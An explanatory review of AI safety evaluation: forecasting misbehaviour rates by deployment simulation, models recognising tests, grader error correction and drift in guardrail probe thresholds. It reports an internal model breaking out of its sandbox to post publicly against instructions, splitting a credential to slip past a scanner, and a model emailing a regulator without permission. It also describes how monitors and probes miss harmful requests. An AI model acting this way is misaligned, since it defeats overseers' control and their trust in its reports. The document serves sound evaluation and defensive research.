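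The overall test depends heavily on a few behaviours, because its scoring rule gives more weight to common ones. The simulation lost most on invented facts and calculator hacking and gained most on tool results, while its gains and losses on the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out. The April registration mistakenly gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the old rates look like worse predictors than they were. Before the team corrected this error, *p* was 0.20.

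The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled. Finding that a behaviour exists appears to be easier than predicting how common it will be, since the third step of the method, the search for new misbehaviour, would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

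### An unfaithful simulation and a changed mix

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. Because this simulation has the right model and the right mix of conversations, any remaining difference from the real rates must come from chance or from the simulated conditions, such as a tool responding differently. The original forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2, so comparing the two simulations isolates the effect of the changed mix.

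The largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If those had been perfect, the changed mix would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If poor simulation halves a forecast and an outdated mix raises it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low.

OpenAI considers this encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee how people will use a model. The researchers suspect that much of the error came from generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were released only a few months apart, for similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a sudden expansion of what a model can do.

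Simulating tools is harder for agents, which may take hundreds of actions on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. They gave that model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

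A third model then tried to tell the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the extra information and in 49.5% with it, where 50% would be chance. This is good evidence that the simulation looked realistic to this judge, but a realistic-looking simulation could still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4's simulated and actual rates of misbehaviour were similar.

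### Public conversations and rare failures

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used older OpenAI models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These predictions could help an auditor find large differences between models, but they are too inaccurate to give a precise rate. The same approach might work less well for other companies' models, since both the public conversations and the real rates came from ChatGPT.

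The private data have a limit too. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Such behaviours produce too few events in the sample, a problem that also affects the recalibration of clinical models. In a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure at that limit would still occur 500 times a day. A failure with a rate of one in ten million messages would occur ten times a day, but a simulation of one million messages would have only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

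Tests with difficult prompts are still necessary for rare and severe failures. Researchers could also simulate use from old conversations, sample the risky ones more heavily, and then weight the results to match how often such conversations occur in real use. This requires knowing that frequency, and it can't reveal a failure that none of the old conversations would provoke.

### Whether a model can recognise a test

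Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or tests. They also used AI monitors to look for reasoning about how someone might assess or oversee the model.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
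| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| A software benchmark, SWE-Bench | 100% | 29% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations that it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 1 of every 100,000 test conversations and 95 of every 100,000 real ones. A deployment simulation that the model could not distinguish from real use would give the correct rate of 95 per 100,000.

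The high figures in the table show that GPT-5.2 can recognise conventional tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model can notice these without changing its answer. But the monitors judged that reasoning about oversight affected the model's decisions more often in tests for scheming and cheating than in the simulation.

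Some tests need situations that are too rare or dangerous to find in ordinary conversations, so researchers must invent them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests more realistic. In their audits, one AI model tested another by playing the user and the tools. At each turn, the first model wrote several possible actions and revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. That copy then chose the version that looked most like real use.

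Realism was measured by showing the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asking which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. With the new procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%. GPT-5.5 chose it 6% of the time, up from 1%, so it could still usually tell the difference.

More realistic audits also found different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the original audits made the harm obvious. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour, largely because the new audits lacked the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator without permission. Making a test more realistic can therefore change the mix of situations as well as the model's belief about whether it is being tested,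 and a change in the failure rate is not enough to tell which of these caused it.

The same uncertainty affects the security tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. If the reason is better training, the improvement should also appear in real use, but it might not if the models recognised the tests.

### Tasks that outlast the tests

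OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture. A limited group of employees used it under monitoring.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest rules asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the submission.

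In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it included an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. Each step might have seemed acceptable on its own, but the sequence was meant to evade a control.

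Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to fail. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 0.1% in a task of 10 actions and 39% in a task of 5,000. An analyst could calculate the risk of long tasks from short tests if the chance per action stayed the same, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it doesn't. The model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and because it was persistent, it reached situations that earlier models never did.

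These failures would also have been hard to predict by replaying an earlier model's work. The records stop where that model gave up, so a simulation would have to generate everything after that point. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can stop it. The company then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. These tasks were again chosen because of past failures, so the results can't give a failure rate for ordinary work. OpenAI restored limited access and reported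 no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Those weeks of monitored use are more relevant to the real rate, although a short period with few users may contain few of the rarest situations.

### A low-risk judgement based on limited capability

A company can also argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody can predict how often it will misbehave. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. All three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems.

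The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

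A judgement that one model is safe may not apply to a more capable successor, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned model of its ability could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the successor has the same 10% chance of misalignment but a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk rises to 1 in 100. The first model was safe mostly because it was less capable.

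The judgement can extend to a new model if someone shows that it has the same limitation, but showing this is becoming difficult. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

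The judgement may also soon be out of date. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

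According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion also covered future models within a specified scope. Stating a scope is better than assuming that the conclusion holds for every successor. But the scope has to exclude any model with abilities that the earlier ones lacked, and people most need an answer for those models.

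Evidence about alignment might carry over from one model to the next where evidence about capability does not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. This inference resembles forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour from GPT-5.2's, which worked well for many behaviours and badly for those that changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment is limited because capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

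### Whether tests of a model can establish alignment in use

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the software around it, including its instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and human oversight. They argue that a test of *M* alone can't determine *B*, even in principle, unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

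In their example, two clinics build medical assistants from the same model. The first clinic sends a doctor's question about a drug interaction directly to the model, which answers it. The second requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. The assistants behave differently in a way that matters for safety, but any test of the model alone would give both the same score.

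Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models with four sets of instructions, using 180 conversations. Independent raters scored how well each answer helped the user check it, from 0 to 2. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A developer therefore can't measure how much instructions improve one model's score and assume they will improve another's by the same amount. The sample was small, and the experiment measured only a few aspects of conversation, so it does not show how much other kinds of misbehaviour depend on instructions.

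The researchers answer four objections:

- **Only tests of models are practical on a large scale and comparable between companies.** They reply that a comparable score can still measure the wrong thing, and that researchers could compare models inside the same fixed software.
- **Companies already monitor their products.** They reply that figures such as clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether users can check its answers.
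- **Their review of existing tests was too small.** They had found that none of 11 well-known benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers. They added five more and found the same.
- **They chose criteria that would produce this result.** They accept that other criteria would give a different review, but maintain that a claim about a deployed system needs evidence from that level.

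The second reply is less convincing when a company measures lies, invented facts and harmful content in real conversations, as OpenAI did. This monitoring directly concerns users' interests, but it begins only after release unless the company also simulates deployment.

The central argument is valid, but it shows only that tests of a model are not enough on their own. They can still be informative if the model's behaviour varies little between settings. The WildChat results suggest that a test can predict something about a model's behaviour in use even when the test conversations are years out of date. A model's inability to do something can also support a conclusion about many settings at once, provided no available software or tools would supply the missing ability.

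Deployment simulation comes closer to measuring *B* because it includes the product's instructions and its users' conversations, but only for the product it simulates. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and all use through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build their own products. If a hospital built a medical assistant on GPT-5.4 through the API, its instructions, tools and users could all differ from those in the forecast. The hospital could replay its own conversations before changing models, but it would have none before its first release.

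## Graders and alarms validated on different data

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour and the real rates it compared them with both came from AI models that graded replies. Such graders make mistakes, like all automatic detectors, and how much the mistakes matter depends on how people use the results. To estimate how often a model lies, someone can subtract the expected number of false positives from the total without knowing which flags were wrong. That correction doesn't help people who have to act on each flag, because they still have to read the false alarms to find the true ones. Both uses rely on error rates measured on other data.

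### Reusing a grader's measured errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's example, a grader passes 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the grader passes 60% of its answers. If the model improves to 90%, the grader passes 84%, so a gain of 40 points looks like 24. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

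An analyst can correct a grader's score by measuring the grader's error rates on a sample of answers that people have labeled. The analyst can reuse those rates on other data if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This is the label shift assumption applied to verdicts, and it fails if, for example, a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive than those in the sample.

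When cases are rare, a small change in the false positive rate can make the estimated base rate far too high or too low. The earlier test flagged 8.4% of a population, which implied a base rate of 4%, given a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose these numbers describe a grader that looks for deception in a chatbot's replies. Its developers measured the 5% on short conversations, but the rate is 8% on the longer ones in real use. The true base rate is then (0.084 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.005, or 0.5%, so the developers' estimate is eight times too high. A larger error in sensitivity would matter much less. If the grader caught 80% of deceptive replies instead of 90%, and the false positive rate were still 5%, the base rate would be 4.5%.

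Many of the behaviours that OpenAI tracked were far rarer than this. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies and a grader has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the grader also flags about 100 replies that don't contain the behaviour. If the false positive rate rose to 0.11%, the corrected estimate would roughly double.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs chosen around AI reviews, but also applied them to pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates are the same for those pairs plausible but untested. The false positive rate of 3.2% comes from only three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

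### Youden's J

Youden's J is a grader's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. As long as the grader's error rates stay the same, the raw gap is J times the true gap. Lee and colleagues' grader has a J of 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.6, so a true gain of 40 points appeared as 24 points.

The correction reverses this by dividing by J, which also magnifies every error in the measurements. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

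variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − *b*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *m*₀ + *b*² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m*₁] / J²

Here *p* is the share of *n* new cases that the grader flags, and *b* is the estimated base rate. The false positive rate *f* is estimated from *m*₀ labelled negative cases, and the sensitivity *s* from *m*₁ labelled positive ones. The variance has J² in its denominator, so halving J doubles the margin of error if nothing else changes.

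The next table assumes 100 labelled cases of each class, an unlimited number of new cases, a base rate of 50%, and a grader that is equally accurate on both classes.

| J | Accuracy on each class | 95% margin of error in the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | ±5 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | ±16 points |
| 0.2 | 60% | ±34 points |
| 0.1 | 55% | ±69 points |

When J is 0.1, the analyst learns almost nothing from 200 labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude a J of exactly 0 from its results.

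The formula also shows which cases to label. At a base rate of 1%, an error in the false positive rate moves the estimate 99 times as far as an equal error in sensitivity. Someone measuring rare misbehaviour should therefore use most of the labels on replies without it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each class first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

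The same kind of grader can have a very different J on different tasks. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports an average J of 0.41 for choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. At a J of 0.05, the correction multiplies errors by 20.

A grader can also have a low J because it misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If it reported faults in 10% of cases, the true share would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the false positive rate. The study presents these figures as a rough illustration, because it had to assume the false positive rates and measured sensitivity by kind of fault instead of by case. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no correction can recover the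 fault rate for that set.

### When only the base rate changes

Continuous calibration uses the grader's numerical score, which a pass-or-fail verdict discards. An analyst fits a map from scores to correct labels, often by isotonic regression, then applies the map to new scores and averages the results. Like the calibration maps for language models' confidence, this map reflects the base rate of the data used to fit it.

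Landesberg and Narayan tested how varying the base rate in the labelled data affects the estimate, using 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers for which the preferred answer was known. Answer A was better in about 51% of the test pairs. When A was better in 30% of the labelled pairs, continuous calibration underestimated the true share by 14 points, and when A was better in 70%, it overestimated the share by 14 points. The estimate moved only about a third of the way from the labelled data's base rate to the test data's. The Rogan-Gladen estimates were off by less than 0.7 points on average.

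The test favoured Rogan-Gladen because the researchers changed the class balance but not the cases within each class. When the labelled data had the same base rate as the test data, continuous calibration was more precise than Rogan-Gladen, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2. Keeping the scores is therefore better when people can label a random sample of the target data. If the labels come from data with a different base rate, Rogan-Gladen is safer, or the analyst can apply the odds correction to the calibrated scores.

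### When a grader's errors differ between models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a shift under which the Rogan-Gladen correction fails. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions. A larger model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right choice. Since the correct answers were known, Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true value.

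The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The "Qwen's errors" column corrects both models' accuracies using the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers, as a developer might do after paying for labels on an older model. The "Own errors" column corrects each model's accuracy using the grader's error rates on that model's answers.

| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Qwen's errors | Own errors | PPI++ |
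|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the grader rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Gemma may have reached some of the rejected answers through poor reasoning, which would make the grader look worse than it was. The raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates divides that gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened it to 33 points, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. A developer using this correction would have wrongly concluded, with confidence, that Qwen was more accurate.

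Fiedler derives the error that comes from using model B's error rates for model A:

error = [*b* × (*s*A − *s*B) + (1 − *b*) × (*f*A − *f*B)] / J of B

In this formula, *b* is A's true accuracy, *s* is the share of correct answers the grader passes, and *f* is the share of wrong answers it passes. For Gemma in biology, the formula gives −46 points. The estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24% and the true value was 77%, so the borrowed error rates explain most of the 53-point difference.

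Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. In biology, this would have given a clear warning. In mathematics and engineering, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between nearly equal models. In engineering, J partly hid the grader's leniency toward Gemma. The grader passed 36% of Gemma's wrong answers, compared with 20% of Qwen's, but it also passed slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which reduced the difference in J. Comparing the models on each error rate separately would have revealed the leniency.

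In law, the comparison between models was accurate by luck. The raw gap between their pass rates almost matched the true gap, even though the grader had passed about 70% of each model's answers when fewer than 35% were correct.

Using separate error rates removes this bias but requires many more labels. In biology, the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also got a wide interval for a difference, from −15 to +20 points, when it corrected two conditions of an experiment separately with 48 labelled cases each.

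PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests. It takes the model's accuracy on a sample that people have labelled and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's pass rates on the remaining answers and on the sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the grader is poor, so a useless grader does little harm. Even so, PPI++ overstated the gap in biology by a factor of three. It also needs labelled answers from every new model, an expense that developers hoped to avoid by reusing error rates.

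A less demanding option is to check whether an old calibration still works before relying on it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new model and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. Their calibration, fitted on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, passed this test for a larger Llama model and for the same model with different instructions. It failed for a version made to give confusing, low-quality answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version still ranked last, so the error changed its score but not its rank. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 points. A check with 50 pass-or-fail labels could easily miss an error of that size.

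### Alarms when real cases are rare

Some machine-learning conferences now screen submitted papers for references that a language model has invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested screening tools on a set of references of which 54% were fabricated or had false details. The paper gives about 2% as a realistic rate for actual submissions, though nobody knows the rate precisely. The table shows how this difference affects precision, the share of flagged references that are false.

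| Tool | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Suppose a conference uses GPT-5.1 to check 10,000 references, 200 of which are false. It would flag 167 of the false ones and 4,028 real ones, so 24 of every 25 flags would wrongly cast doubt on an author. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the tools developed independently of the test, but about five in six of its flags would still be wrong.

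The tools are in the same order in both columns because a flag with a higher likelihood ratio has higher precision at every base rate. A conference could therefore trust the test's ranking by precision but find that even the best tool creates too much work.

Other rankings do not transfer. In the test, GPT-5.1 had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.77 against 0.63). At a base rate of 2%, Gemini would score higher, at 0.24 against 0.08. The choice between Gemini and Opus also depends on the base rate. In the test, Opus was the better choice if missing a false reference was at least a fifth as bad as a false alarm. At 2%, a miss would have to be about 12 times as bad as a false alarm to justify Opus's extra flags. Kim and colleagues agree that a tool with many false alarms can be the right choice when misses are very serious or people have time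 to check.

These calculations assume that each tool's error rates stay the same, but many changed. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test and 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, probably because it did not recognise papers published after its training data ended. Rewording the instructions moved models' false positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. Rates also changed over time for the same named model. Opus 4.7, which Kim and colleagues used through an outside provider, wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

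### Alarm thresholds after a model update

Developers can also detect harmful requests with a probe that reads a language model's activations. They set the probe's threshold once, for example so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts. If they then update the language model without changing the probe, the probe reads activations it was not trained on.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect of 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts each, which gave 18 results. The table shows three of these results.

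| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | about 1% to 3% | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. A developer who checked only the ranking would have missed these changes, because no AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

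An update can cause this by moving nearly all the scores in the same direction. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would leave the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts would then exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts would rise by the same amount, so the order would not change. In the experiments, updates also changed the spread of the scores. Together, the changes in average and spread predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered tests.

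In the first row of the table, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts after the update, but it also raised many more false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts would produce about 400 true alarms and 10,000 false ones before the update, and about 800 true alarms and 151,000 false ones after it. Precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%.

How often this happens to real products is uncertain. Eight of the ten large rises came from a first group of nine results, mostly for updates that turned a base model into a chat model. A company with a working chatbot would seldom make such a change. In a second group, mainly new versions of chat models and further steps in their training, three of nine results changed by a factor of two or more. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

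Safety training may push a probe's false positive rate further off target than other training does. When Shire and Kim trained one Mistral model further on safety examples, the false positive rate missed its target by over five times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as after the same amount of general training. They suggest that the safety examples moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

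A developer can detect these changes without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim ran such prompts through each updated model and estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of their scores. The check raised an alarm if the estimate had at least doubled or halved. They tested it on the first group of updates, with probes at many layers. It caught 92% of the cases in which the real rate had changed that much, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold worked about as well, catching 94% and passing 89%.

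If the rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts under the updated model. In the first group, this brought the false positive rate to within 2% of its target on average. It did not always restore the share of harmful prompts the probe caught. For the Mistral chat model, that share was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. Measuring this share requires labelled harmful prompts. The reset requires stored prompts that resemble the harmless prompts users currently send.

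The reset works at any base rate because it uses only harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested the alternative of using live traffic and choosing a threshold that flags the same share of all prompts as before. The share of harmful prompts in that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, so they took up most of the allowed flags and pushed the threshold up. The probes then caught only 21% to 23% of the harmful prompts in the main set.

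### Setting a threshold on one kind of data and testing it on another

A developer can look for such failures before release by testing a threshold on data unlike the data used to set it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google uses in its Gemini products.

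The probes' training data included ordinary traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test traffic came from another. The validation traffic contained no coding requests, while the test traffic contained only coding requests. The test set also included multi-turn conversations and very long prompts, both absent from the validation set. Most of the probes were also trained without long prompts.

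The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the validation errors. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. These weights suit a setting where nearly all prompts are harmless and a false alarm matters less on a security question than on an ordinary request.

Some detectors' results show why the separation was useful. Ordinary long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

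| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 88% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% |

On short prompts, the false alarm rates are all close to 1% or below. On long prompts, the linear probe misses nearly all harmful requests, because it averages over so many tokens that a short harmful request barely changes the score. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores anywhere in the text, so a long text gives harmless tokens many more chances to produce a high score. The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average.

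If the team had also set the thresholds on long prompts, the table would have shown how well each probe can do after tuning for such prompts, instead of how well its threshold carries over. The evaluation covers only the shifts the researchers thought to include. They also compared the probe designs on the test data before choosing one, so the selected probe's results may be slightly too favourable.

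If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of even the selected probe's flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a two-stage system in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8% of prompts, the system had a lower error than either detector alone, although the difference was uncertain. The prompts that reach the second stage differ from typical traffic because the probe has already scored them as suspicious. Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of short ordinary prompts, but it flagged 14% of harmless questions about security. Its false positive rate in the second stage could be much closer to 14%, so a developer would have to measure it on the prompts that the probe passes on.
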